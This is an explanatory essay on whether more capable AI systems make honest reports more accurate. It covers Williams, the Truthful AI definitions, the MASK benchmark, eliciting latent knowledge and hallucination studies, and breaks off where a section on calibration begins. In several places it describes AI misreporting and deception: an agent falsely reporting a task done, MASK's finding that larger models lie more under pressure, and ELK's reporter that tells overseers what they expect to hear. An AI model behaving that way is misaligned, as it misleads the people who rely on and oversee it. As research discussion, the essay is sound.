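# Does Growing AI Capability Close the Gap Between Sincere and Accurate Reports?

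## Sincere reports and accurate reports

AI systems often tell people things they have not seen for themselves, such as what a long document contains, whether a program works, or what the system has just done for them. Such a report can be false because the system says something it does not believe, or because what it believes is false. How far people can rely on an honest system's reports depends on how often its beliefs are right, and on whether they are right more often as systems become more capable.

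Suppose an operator asks an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and use software) to back up a company's customer records. The agent starts the copy, sees no error message and writes, "The backup is complete," which it believes. But the disk filled up halfway through, and half the records are missing from the copy. The agent's report is sincere (or "honest") because it matches what the agent believes, but inaccurate because it does not match the facts. If the operator then wipes the old server, the company loses the missing records, as it would have if the agent had lied.

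A report is sincere if the speaker believes it and accurate if it is true. It can be both, only one, or neither.

| What the agent believes | What happened | "The backup is complete" |
|---|---|---|
| The backup finished | It finished | Sincere and accurate |
| The backup finished | It failed | Sincere but inaccurate, an honest mistake |
| The backup failed | It failed | Insincere and inaccurate, an ordinary lie |
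| The backup failed | It finished | Insincere but accurate, a lie that happens to be true |

The case in the last row could easily happen. For example, an agent might see its first attempt fail, miss the automatic retry that succeeds, and report success only to get the task off its list. The operator would then have a true belief about the task, even though the agent is untrustworthy.

### Williams on Accuracy and Sincerity

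Bernard Williams (2002), in *Truth and Truthfulness*, treated sincerity and accuracy as separate virtues. He imagines a small society with a shared language and no writing. Its members are in different places at different times, so each sees things the others cannot, and all of them gain by sharing what they know. The shared information is useful only if members take care to get their beliefs right, which Williams calls Accuracy, and then pass on what they really believe, which he calls Sincerity. A hunter who has found prey and wants to keep it for the family has a motive not to be sincere. Williams restated the point in a London Review of Books essay, *Why Philosophy Needs History*, which says that people need to be reliable observers and that others need to be able to trust what they say. Each virtue is of little use without the other. Peter Levine, in *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue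 of the humanities*, remarks that there is little use in being sincere about childish fantasies, or in working hard to understand reality and then keeping the results to oneself.

Sincerity and accuracy guard against different temptations. Speakers can ask whether to tell the truth, but they cannot ask in the same way whether to believe it, since believing something already means taking it as true. They can ask how much trouble to go to in finding out what is true. This takes time and effort and is sometimes dangerous, and Williams calls it an investigative investment. Accuracy is the virtue that leads people to make that investment instead of accepting "any belief-shaped thing that comes into their head". The backup agent could have opened the copy and counted the records but did not, and being more sincere would not have led it to check.

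Williams's Accuracy, with a capital letter, is a kind of care, whereas an accurate report is one that matches the facts, and careful people are sometimes wrong. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a hypothetical speaker who shouts a warning about a bear whenever an enemy approaches in a convincing bear suit. The warning is sincere and the speaker has been as careful as the circumstances allow, but there is no bear. The reviewer uses the case to ask whether the two virtues can deliver truth or only well-justified belief. The speaker's care is evidence that a report is true, but a listener who acts on the report depends on its being true.

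For Williams, sincerity also requires more than not lying. Suppose a woman who has been opening your mail tells you, "Someone has been opening your mail." She believes this and it is true, but she has misled you, because you naturally take her to mean somebody else. Similarly, an agent that knew half the records were missing could write, "The copy command ran without errors." A check that only compared the statement with the agent's belief would have to pass this report as sincere, even though a statement can match a belief perfectly and still deceive.

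### Honest AI and truthful AI

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, carried the distinction over to machines and wrote it down in logic. For every statement S:

- an AI system is *honest* if stating S implies believing S;
- it is *undeluded* if believing S implies that S is true;
- it is *truthful* if stating S implies that S is true.

The third implication follows from the first two, so a system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful. If greater capability made systems less deluded, honest systems would become more truthful. The inference is valid, but evidence is needed on how close real systems come to being undeluded.

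Truthfulness does not strictly imply honesty, since a system might state truths it disbelieves, as in the last row of the table. Evans and colleagues still think a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest, presumably because a system that said what it believed false would need extraordinary luck to always be right. They also note that a system with no beliefs that makes no statements meets all three definitions, so meeting them is valuable only if the system also has useful things to say. They think complete honesty may be possible, but hardly anyone can make many statements without ever being wrong, so by "truthful AI" they mean a system that rarely states falsehoods.

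Evans and colleagues recommend holding AI systems to truthfulness instead of honesty. An inspector can check whether the backup exists without settling what the agent believed. A rule that required only honesty would also give a system that could gain from a falsehood a reason to come to believe it, which they call strategic delusion. Large systems raise another difficulty. In their example, a company spokesperson tells the public something that she believes but her colleagues know is false. One might say that the company lied, though she did not. Similarly, if one program copies the records, another summarises the log and a third writes to the operator, the third can sincerely give a false account of a failure that the first recorded.

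Since no system can always be right, *Truthful AI* proposes that AI systems avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such. "The backup is complete", said without checking, may well be one. This standard comes close to requiring Williams's investigative investment.

These writers define "lie" differently. Williams defines a lie as an assertion that the speaker believes is false and makes to deceive the hearer about its content, so a lie can turn out to be true. Evans and colleagues define an AI lie as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure toward truth. Their definition doesn't depend on what the system believes, because they doubted that anyone could say what the AI systems of 2021 believed.

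### What it means for a model to believe something

That doubt matters because honesty means that a statement matches a belief, so the concept doesn't apply where there is no belief. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) concede in *The Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, that honesty has no operational definition when researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true.

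*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) offers a working definition of a model's belief. It is the answer the model gives to a factual question when it is under no pressure to deceive, if that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should say so when asked, and should also direct a traveller looking for the capital to Paris. To identify a belief, the researchers ask the model a neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two indirect questions. A second language model reads the replies and records the answer each one states or implies. If the replies conflict, or the model does not know, the researchers record "no belief" and do not count anything the model says on the matter as a lie.

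They then place the model in a situation where a falsehood would be convenient and compare its statement with its belief. The model lies if it states something that differs from its belief and intends the receiver to accept the statement as true, and it is inaccurate if the belief itself is false. They can therefore score honesty and accuracy separately, and the two scores change differently as models scale.

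The definition is workable, but the benchmark does not test for intent to mislead. Its designers instead tried to build that intent into the scenarios. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that this always works. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with narrated gestures and a rigid posture, as though writing a scene in a novel. MASK would score the reply as dishonest, although writing a character's dialogue is not lying.

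A prompt can also change the belief itself. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the idea. In MASK's scenarios, by contrast, a single sentence was almost always enough to end the role-play. If the prompt really changed what Gemini believed, a neutral question in another conversation would recover a belief that Gemini no longer held in the prompted one. Questioning is also least reliable in the case that matters most, when a model is sustaining a lie, because the model may answer every follow-up consistently, just as a sincere one would.

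Some philosophers want more than consistent answers. Herrmann and Levinstein, as summarised in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), hold that an attribution of belief should meet conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Use matters most for agents, since an agent acts on what it believes. Smolin and Wilder come close to testing this condition in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They gave each model 16 differently worded requests about the same case, such as whether a patient had kidney disease or whether a player in a game of Werewolf was the werewolf. Some requests asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From some of the replies they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. The predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but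 did much worse for weaker ones.

This is decent evidence that "belief" is a useful word for what capable models have, but it does not show that a model has only one belief per question. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, about half the variation in the probabilities they gave depended on the preceding reasoning. Copies of one model can therefore hold different beliefs, so finding out what the backup agent believes means asking that copy, with its session's log in its context. Smolin and Wilder allow that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that a model believes anything. The sceptic can read "belief" as shorthand for a stable pattern of answers and choices, and most questions about accuracy still make sense on that reading.

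### The gap as a quantity

The gap between sincere and accurate reports is the share of sincere reports that are false. For yes-or-no questions the arithmetic is short. Let *a* be the chance that the system's belief is true, and *h* the chance that it reports its belief instead of the opposite. A report is true if the system sincerely states a true belief, or if it insincerely denies a false one. Assuming that lies fall equally on true and false beliefs,

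P(true report) = *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*).

If *a* = 0.95 and *h* = 0.9, then 900 of 1,000 reports are sincere, and 855 of those are true. The other 100 are lies, 5 of which are true by accident. In total, 860 reports are true, a rate of 0.86. If *h* = 1, the second term of the formula is zero and the rate equals *a*, or 0.95. Perfect honesty therefore adds nine percentage points, and honesty cannot add any more. The gap between sincere and accurate reports is 1 − *a*, or 5%, in both cases, because greater honesty increases the number of sincere reports without making each one more likely to be true.

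The value of honesty also depends on accuracy. Each extra point of *h* raises the chance of a true report by 2*a* − 1 points, which is 0.9 when *a* is 0.95 and 0 when *a* is 0.5. If *a* is below 0.5, a system would mislead people less often by lying.

The gap also depends on which questions the system lies about. If all 100 lies fell on questions where the system's belief was true, the true reports would drop to 850 and the gap would rise to 50 in 900, or about 5.6%. When a question has many possible answers, such as a date or a sum of money, a lie almost never happens to be true, so the second term is close to zero. MASK's honesty score is not quite the same as *h*, because it counts every response that is not a lie, including evasions.

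More seriously, no system has a single value of *a*. Suppose a model has true beliefs on 76 questions out of 100, false beliefs on 4 and no stable belief on the other 20. Its accuracy is 95% if we count only the questions on which it has a belief, and 76% if we count them all. The choice of questions matters at least as much. MASK needs an answer key, so it covers verifiable facts and leaves out contested matters. A high score on it is little evidence that a model would be accurate about whether a company could restore its records from a particular copy.

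Now suppose an agent makes 1,000 routine reports, each with a 99.5% chance of being true, and one report on which a major decision turns, with a 60% chance. The plain average is about 99.46%, which hides the weak report almost completely. Weighting by stakes brings it back. Give each report *i* a weight *wᵢ* for the cost of its being false, and compute

*a*(weighted) = Σ*wᵢaᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*.

If an error in the decisive report counts as much as 1,000 routine errors, weighted accuracy is just under 80%. The routine reports contain five expected errors and the decisive report 0.4, so the decisive report accounts for most of the expected loss once an error in it counts more than 12.5 times as much as a routine error.

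The two averages also respond to different improvements. Raising routine accuracy from 99.5% to 99.9% increases the plain average to about 99.86% but leaves the weighted average at roughly 80%. Raising the accuracy of the decisive report from 60% to 70% hardly changes the plain average but increases the weighted one to nearly 85%. A system can therefore improve a great deal by the usual measure while the reports that matter most stay about as unreliable as before.

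Somebody has to choose the weights, and they can't always tell beforehand how much harm an error will do. Levine makes a related point about Williams's virtue, that a speaker can spend too much effort checking a statement from which little follows. But to judge that, the speaker has to know what follows. "The backup is complete" is usually a routine line in a log, and the agent may have no way of knowing that the operator plans to wipe the server that evening. Unless the agent's stated confidence tracks its chance of being right, the operator also can't tell the 60% report from the others.

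## The argument that capability closes the gap

One possible response to honest mistakes is to wait for better systems. More capable systems know more and reason better, so an honest system's beliefs, and therefore its reports, should be true more often. This argument can draw on *Representation Engineering*, in which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) divide a model's false statements into dishonesty and capability failures, which are honest mistakes. An honest system makes only honest mistakes, and greater capability should reduce those. Zou and colleagues do not make this argument themselves. They concluded that larger models have better internal models of truth, but warned that this may not make their output more truthful unless they are also honest.

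### The premises

Even if honesty is granted, it takes five premises to reach the conclusion that honest mistakes will do less harm as systems improve:

1. More capable systems have more accurate beliefs.
2. This holds for the questions that matter, as well as on average.
3. Where a system lacks knowledge, it knows this and says so.
4. People catch the remaining errors at least as often as before.
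5. People do not come to rely on reports faster than the reports improve.

The first premise links capability to truth. The second is necessary because a system can improve overall without improving on the reports that matter most, as the weighted average showed.

The third premise matters because no system knows everything. An operator who reads "I could not confirm that the copy is complete" will probably check before wiping anything. If the agent makes a confident guess instead, the operator has no reason to check.

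The last two premises concern the people who receive the reports. Suppose an agent makes 10 false reports in every 1,000 and reviewers catch 9 of them. A better agent makes only 5, but these are subtler and reviewers catch 3. The number that get through rises from 1 to 2. Greater reliance can also cancel the gains. Evans and colleagues expected future systems to make fewer accidental mistakes and to be more trusted as a result. If operators then stop checking their backups, a rare mistake may do more harm than the common ones used to.

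The argument could still work without one of its premises. For example, a steep enough fall in errors would outweigh somewhat weaker checking. But anyone who gives up a premise has to show that the gains elsewhere are large enough to make up for it.

The narrower conclusion that sincere reports become more accurate can follow from premise 1 or premise 3 alone. Premise 1 is enough if the system keeps answering the same kinds of question, though people may well give better systems harder ones. To see how premise 3 can be enough, suppose a system sincerely answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. If it learns to say "I don't know" to 60 of those 100 and answers the rest as before, 40 of its 940 reports are false. The gap shrinks from 10% to about 4.3%, even though the system has learned nothing new about the subject matter. Premise 2 is needed only for a claim about the important reports,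 and premises 4 and 5 have no bearing on accuracy.

### Three versions of the claim

"Capability closes the gap" could mean at least three things:

- **The limit version:** as capability grows without bound, honesty comes to guarantee truth.
- **The trend version:** the gap narrows steadily as systems become more capable.
- **The expert version:** a capable system's sincere reports are more accurate than a human expert's.

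The trend version could be true and the limit version false if the gap kept narrowing but never fell below 2%. A system could also beat the experts long after its gap had stopped narrowing.

The limit version is about an ideal, so one coherent hypothetical case of an ideally capable, honest system making a false report would refute it without an experiment. Testing the trend version requires measurements. It would be less plausible if more capable models' sincere reports were false at least as often as weaker models' on the same questions. One bad model would refute only the claim that the gap closes steadily, but a long plateau would be stronger evidence against the trend.

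The expert version is false if experts do better than the system on some important questions, perhaps because an engineer can walk into the server room and the system cannot. Even if the expert version is true, it may not be very reassuring. If experts are right 60% of the time on some hard question and the system is right 65% of the time, the system is more accurate than the experts, but 35% of its reports are still false.

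Huh and colleagues (2024) argue for something close to the trend version in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They say that as models grow, their internal representations (the patterns of numbers that encode their inputs) become more alike because they are converging on a statistical model of the reality behind the data. They propose three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are better at finding the best representation, and neural networks favour simple solutions, more strongly as they get larger. If scale does drive models towards an accurate model of reality, hallucinations (false statements by a model) should decrease with scale. Huh and colleagues say this depends on the training data being a sufficiently lossless and diverse set of measurements, which may not materialise.

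The evidence for convergence now looks weaker than it did. Huh and colleagues compared models by checking which items each one places close together. Agreement between vision and language models rose with scale, but only to 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Gröger and colleagues later published *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that model scale can itself inflate similarity scores, and that the upward trends in several measures of overall similarity largely disappeared once they corrected for this. Larger models did still agree more about which items are close together.

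Models that agree can still be wrong, since they may have learned the same mistake from the same textbooks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations, but not necessarily on a single underlying reality. Huh and colleagues accept a similar limit, since they expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, not to be free of them.

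### A perfect reasoner with one sensor

A thought experiment is enough to test the limit version. A diamond sits in a sealed vault, and every night an AI system reports whether it is still there. The system is honest and never makes an error of reasoning, but it can see the vault only through one camera. A thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens, a trick borrowed from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). Suppose the photograph matches the usual view exactly. The system then reports, "The diamond is safe." The report is sincere, well reasoned and false. An even more capable system would report the same thing, because the image contains no evidence of the theft.

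Bayes' rule, which tells a reasoner how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. Let ε be the probability, before the system looks, that a thief has taken the diamond and covered the lens, and ignore other kinds of theft. The camera shows a diamond whether or not this has happened, so

P(theft | image) = (ε × 1) / (ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 1) = ε.

Looking at the image does not change the probability. Suppose the system guards 10,000 vaults and thieves have stolen the diamonds from 10 of them, so ε is 0.001. The system is 99.9% sure that each diamond is safe, and 99.9% of them are. It is perfectly calibrated and its gap is only 0.1%, yet it is wrong about every stolen diamond. If thieves pick the vaults with the most valuable diamonds, its errors also involve the largest losses.

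Next, suppose there is a scale under each diamond, and only one of the ten thieves leaves a matching weight. The system now detects nine thefts, and one of its 9,991 reports of "safe" is false. The extra information has removed nine errors that better reasoning could not have removed.

A defender of the limit version might reply that a capable system would not rely on one camera, but would also ask for a scale or send a guard. This is fair, since finding things out is part of being capable. But what a system can find out also depends on its access, its time and the traces an event has left, and some events leave none. The limit version therefore also has to assume unlimited access to information, which capability alone does not provide.

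The defender could also say that an honest system would report "I am 99.9% sure", which accurately describes the evidence. That is true, but such a report guarantees calibration instead of truth, and an owner whose diamond is missing still does not learn that it is missing.

Huh and colleagues' proof does not cover this case because it assumes that each state of the world produces a distinct observation. With the photograph in place, two states of the vault produce the same image. They acknowledge that the proof does not strictly hold when observations lose information.

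*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the limit version. It describes a proposed system, the Scientist AI, whose core component, the Predictor, estimates how probable a statement is. The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the system's starting assumptions and its data. An earlier paper on the proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes getting this probability by averaging the predictions of all possible theories, with more weight given to those that the evidence supports. The training data would keep "this person claimed X" separate from "X is true", so that the Predictor does not treat a popular claim as a fact.

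Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computation, the Predictor will almost never be confident when the posterior probability does not justify it. For instance, there would be hardly any questions where it gave a probability above 95% and the posterior was below 90%. The proof is short because it assumes that the Predictor converges on the posterior for nearly all the questions it will meet in use. They allow that the error rate may not fall steadily along the way, and that after any finite amount of training the Predictor may be overconfident on rare questions, much as a well-established theory can fail under untested conditions. Premise 2 therefore depends heavily on whether the important questions are among the rare ones.

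The Predictor's answer can therefore be wrong in two ways. It can differ from the posterior, which more computation would correct, or the posterior can be far from the truth, and correcting that takes better data or better starting assumptions. In the vault, the system's answer already equals the posterior, so the whole error is the difference between the posterior and the facts. Bengio and colleagues define honesty in a way that "allows for fallibility", and their safety argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computation.

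### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses a similar vault to pose a different problem. In this case, the AI system has the information that the image is misleading, but the people relying on it do not.

The system, called the SmartVault, operates the building's defences. Its prediction model takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve of. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. But the model could hardly predict what a tampered camera will show unless it had also predicted the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge,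 or ELK, is the problem of getting the model to report knowledge like this.

The obvious approach is to add a "reporter", a second output that draws on the model's internal computations, and to train it on questions that people can answer with confidence. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- a *direct translator*, which puts what the model has worked out into human terms;
- a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as the answer.

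The direct translator, which reports what the AI knows, and the human simulator, which predicts what a person would say, disagree only when the footage would fool a person. That is when the owner most needs the right answer. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator does better because it reproduces them. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues work through a series of training strategies and find none that succeeds in the worst case. Christiano put the chance that one exists at perhaps 50%. Bengio and colleagues think their design would solve part of the problem by making the Predictor reason through explicit statements that people can inspect, but they concede that the Predictor might hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

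All this work assumes that the model has the knowledge. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a worry about situations in which "our systems know things that we don't". Astral Codex Ten likewise assumes that the AI can be fully sure what is happening in the vault, though its owners cannot.

Christiano and colleagues build the same assumption into their test of success. A solution must not give an answer that the model unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. They don't formally define knowledge, but one sign of it is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and helps the model predict. If a thief has covered the only camera with a perfect photograph of the diamond, nothing in the system's computation tracks whether the diamond is still there, so a flawless direct translator would report that it is safe and would pass the test. Solving ELK would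 make the system's reports match its beliefs without making those beliefs more accurate, so the gap would remain.

A solution would still be useful to the vault's owner. If the owner asked whether the system could tell if someone had covered the lens, it would truthfully answer no, and the owner could then install a scale. Christiano and colleagues are reluctant to rely on extra sensors in their own case, partly because they think it is dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the SmartVault itself. That objection does not apply when the system is honest and the thief comes from outside.

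## Whether more capable models hold more accurate beliefs

The covered camera is an extreme case, because no amount of skill could have revealed the theft. Many false beliefs have more ordinary causes, such as a gap in what the system has learned or a slip in its reasoning. Premise 1 is that a more capable system avoids false beliefs of this kind. A theorem about agents gives one reason to expect this, and researchers have also measured it directly.

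### What a capable agent has to learn

A robot that can run many errands in a building must have learned something about the building. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this intuition in *General agents contain world models*. They describe an environment as a set of states and actions, with a fixed probability that each action moves the agent from one state to another. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities. The agent pursues goals with several steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every goal of up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent.

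Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent contain a world model that an observer could extract. If *P* is the true probability of some transition and *P̂* is the extracted estimate, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how likely a stiff door is to open when a robot pushes it. We let the robot aim either for the door to open at most *k* times in a run of pushes or for it to open more than *k* times, and we vary *k*. A competent robot aims for whichever is likelier, so we can estimate roughly how often the door opens from the value of *k* at which the robot switches.

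The largest possible error shrinks as the agent fails less often or handles longer goals, which supports premise 1. The researchers tried the method in a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply. The extracted model's average error was still low, and it fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

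The theorem assumes a finite environment whose probabilities never change, in which the agent can reach any state from any other and always sees the whole state. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. But an agent that guards a vault using one camera can do so as well as any agent could with that camera and still not know that a photograph is covering the lens.

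The theorem also guarantees knowledge only of what the agent's goals depend on. For an agent that handles goals of up to 101 steps with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points for a transition with a probability of 50%, and at most about 1.5 points for one with a probability of 1%. The second bound is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could treat a disk failure that happens once in a hundred backups as impossible and still meet the standard. If nobody ever gives the backup agent a task that depends on whether a copy can be restored, it can do everything people ask of it without learning which copies can be. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without any world model.

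Finally, a world model in this sense is not the same as a set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's behaviour encodes the probabilities, but they make no claim about what the agent knows or whether it uses those probabilities to plan. The agent might still give a false answer, so we also need evidence from asking it questions.

### Accuracy and training compute

In the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues compared the beliefs that models stated under neutral questioning with an answer key for 1,500 examples, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Across 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families, accuracy had a rank correlation of 87.3% with the amount of computation used in training. (At 100%, ranking the models by computation and by accuracy would give the same order.) Honesty had a correlation of −59.9% with computation, so models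 trained with more computation tended to lie more under pressure.

Accuracy rose less steadily than the correlation suggests. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was accurate on 20.8% of questions. Accuracy rose to 64.4% with 14 billion parameters, but only to 66.0% with 72 billion. Llama 3.1 did slightly worse with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion. Gains between generations were often larger. For example, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 62.0%, while the older Llama 2 with 70 billion scored 40.6%. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 82.2%. The newest models in the study date from February 2025, so its results don't show whether accuracy levelled off or kept rising in later generations.

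A model's score on MASK can rise without the gap getting smaller. The score counts true beliefs as a share of all questions, including those on which the model has no stable belief, and larger models have stable beliefs more often. A model that went from 20 true and 10 false beliefs per 100 questions to 60 true and 30 false would triple its score, but a third of its sincere reports would still be false.

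The answer key also has a weakness. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on an answer, Ren and colleagues treated it as correct, and they had a person look it up only when the two disagreed. If both models made the same mistake, any model that repeated it would be scored as accurate. However, the lead authors later checked nearly every example by hand, and a few wrong entries could hardly have produced such a strong correlation. There is good evidence that scale improves accuracy on facts that people can look up.

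### False beliefs learned from people

Language models first learn to predict human text, which contains many falsehoods, so better prediction could make their answers less accurate. TruthfulQA, a benchmark by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, tests how far models repeat common human falsehoods. Ren and colleagues recount that larger models at first did worse on it than smaller ones because they repeated misconceptions more often, but that scores later rose with scale as models grew even larger.

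For example, suppose many web pages claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and a few explain that it doesn't. A small model may have learned neither. A larger one learns the popular claim because it is the most likely text to follow the question. An even larger model may also learn the correction, and learn that it tends to appear in more careful sources, but it could still give either answer. Developers' later training, which rewards correct answers, probably has a large effect on which one it gives. TruthfulQA's questions may also have been in newer models' training data. We can't tell from the reversal alone how much each of these factors contributed.

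It shows that a model trained by imitation need not repeat the mistakes of the people it imitates. But famous misconceptions are a favourable case, because somebody has already written down the correction. If nobody has noticed an error, a model that predicts the literature better will reproduce that error more faithfully.

Outdated medical knowledge falls somewhere in between. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) describes a test of eight popular models on questions from systematic reviews, which pool the studies on a medical question. The main set has 16,501 questions, including 512 whose answers have changed over time. All eight models had memorised some outdated answers. The corrected answers exist, but far more text may give the older ones, which were right at the time.

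### Difficult questions in law, medicine and programming

MASK and TruthfulQA mainly test short answers, but people also want explanations with sources, and they ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both, using 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-ups. The tested model had to cite a source for its factual claims, and a language model judge checked the full sources to see whether they existed and supported the claims. In programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions instead. The hallucination rate is the share of claims, or of whole responses in programming, that failed the check.

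| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Consistent with premise 1, the stronger models in each family hallucinate less, but access to information made a bigger difference. Going from Haiku to Opus, the weakest and strongest Claude models in the test, lowered the hallucination rate by about 20 percentage points, and giving Opus web search lowered it by another 30. With search, Opus's rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2% on medical guidelines but rose slightly in programming.

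With search, the share of Opus's claims on research questions that had a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. But the source still did not support the claim in 29.5% of cases, compared with 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. One cause is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

More reasoning gave mixed results. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, rose to 33.5% with a medium amount, and fell to 25.7% with the most. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one.

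These rates do not measure the gap, because a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. A rate of 60% therefore does not mean that 60% of a model's beliefs are false. The comparisons between models are more informative than the rates themselves. The rates are also out of date, because developers have released much stronger models since Fan and colleagues published them in February 2026.

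Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which they asked models about real but obscure artworks and papers, and about invented ones. The models were more likely to admit ignorance about the invented items and more likely to give false answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that the training data contains just enough about an obscure item to encourage a guess, but too little to make the guess reliable.

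### Easy questions

Errors about obscure papers suggest that models mainly lack rare information, but that does not explain their mistakes on questions that almost anyone can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on tasks such as counting the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. The 544 prompts come in families of four closely related versions, and the main score is the share of families that a model gets right consistently across versions and repeated attempts.

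The five best models got 96 to 98% of single answers right and succeeded at least once in every family, but they averaged only 85.8% on the consistency score. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader. At the low end, one model scored 80 points lower when it had to succeed every time than when one success was enough.

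Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. If a belief is an answer that a model gives consistently, many of these mistakes are not false beliefs, because the same model gets the question right on another attempt, though someone who asks only once can still receive the wrong answer.

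Visual perception accounts for 73% of the remaining errors, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. If a model has misread a picture, reasoning longer from that misreading may not correct it.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy things in general, because Kelly and colleagues, who wrote new questions for it in May and June 2026, kept each one only if at least one of five models then available got it wrong in four attempts.

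### How long known weaknesses last

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, started instead from weaknesses and biases that earlier researchers had reported. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to each effect. They called a finding expired if the trend line showed no more than a fifth of the original effect remaining by the end of that period. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article about the study in the Russian magazine TechInsider, puts the average time to expiry at about 16 months. About 60% of the weaknesses were still visible two years after publication.

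Most of the findings that no longer hold are failures of capability, such as miscounting letters or overlooking a fact in the middle of a long document. Invented citations are the clearest example. In 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely made up a citation. Yet Opus 4.5 often gave faulty references on HalluHard when it had no web search. The two newer models may be better than Opus 4.5, but HalluHard's questions are also harder, and models can stop failing on well-known prompts while still failing on others. Developers can train against a published weakness, so unpublished ones may well fade more slowly.

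Some findings had weakened but not disappeared. Models still give false answers in niche subjects, invent software packages and have trouble with questions that require combining two facts. They also still show the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B may fail to work out that B is A. Most of the findings that persisted or grew stronger concern preferences and judgement. For example, models that act as judges now favour their own output more than the original study found. If such a judge sincerely thinks its own work is better than it is, its report is inaccurate despite the model's greater capability.

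On this evidence, premise 1 is true on average, most clearly for well-documented facts that are easy to check. The remaining errors are concentrated where training text is sparse or out of date, or where the answer depends on examining something carefully. Many practical questions are like this because they concern a particular patient, contract or machine. For example, no training text records whether last night's backup finished, so a larger model has no more information about it than a smaller one until it checks.

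## Whether models know what they do not know

The backup agent cannot know whether last night's backup finished until it opens the copy, but it can know that it hasn't checked, and say so. Premise 3 is that systems recognize and report when they lack knowledge. They can decline to answer, or answer and say how confident they are. How much this helps depends on the calibration and discrimination of their confidence, and a system can have either without the other.

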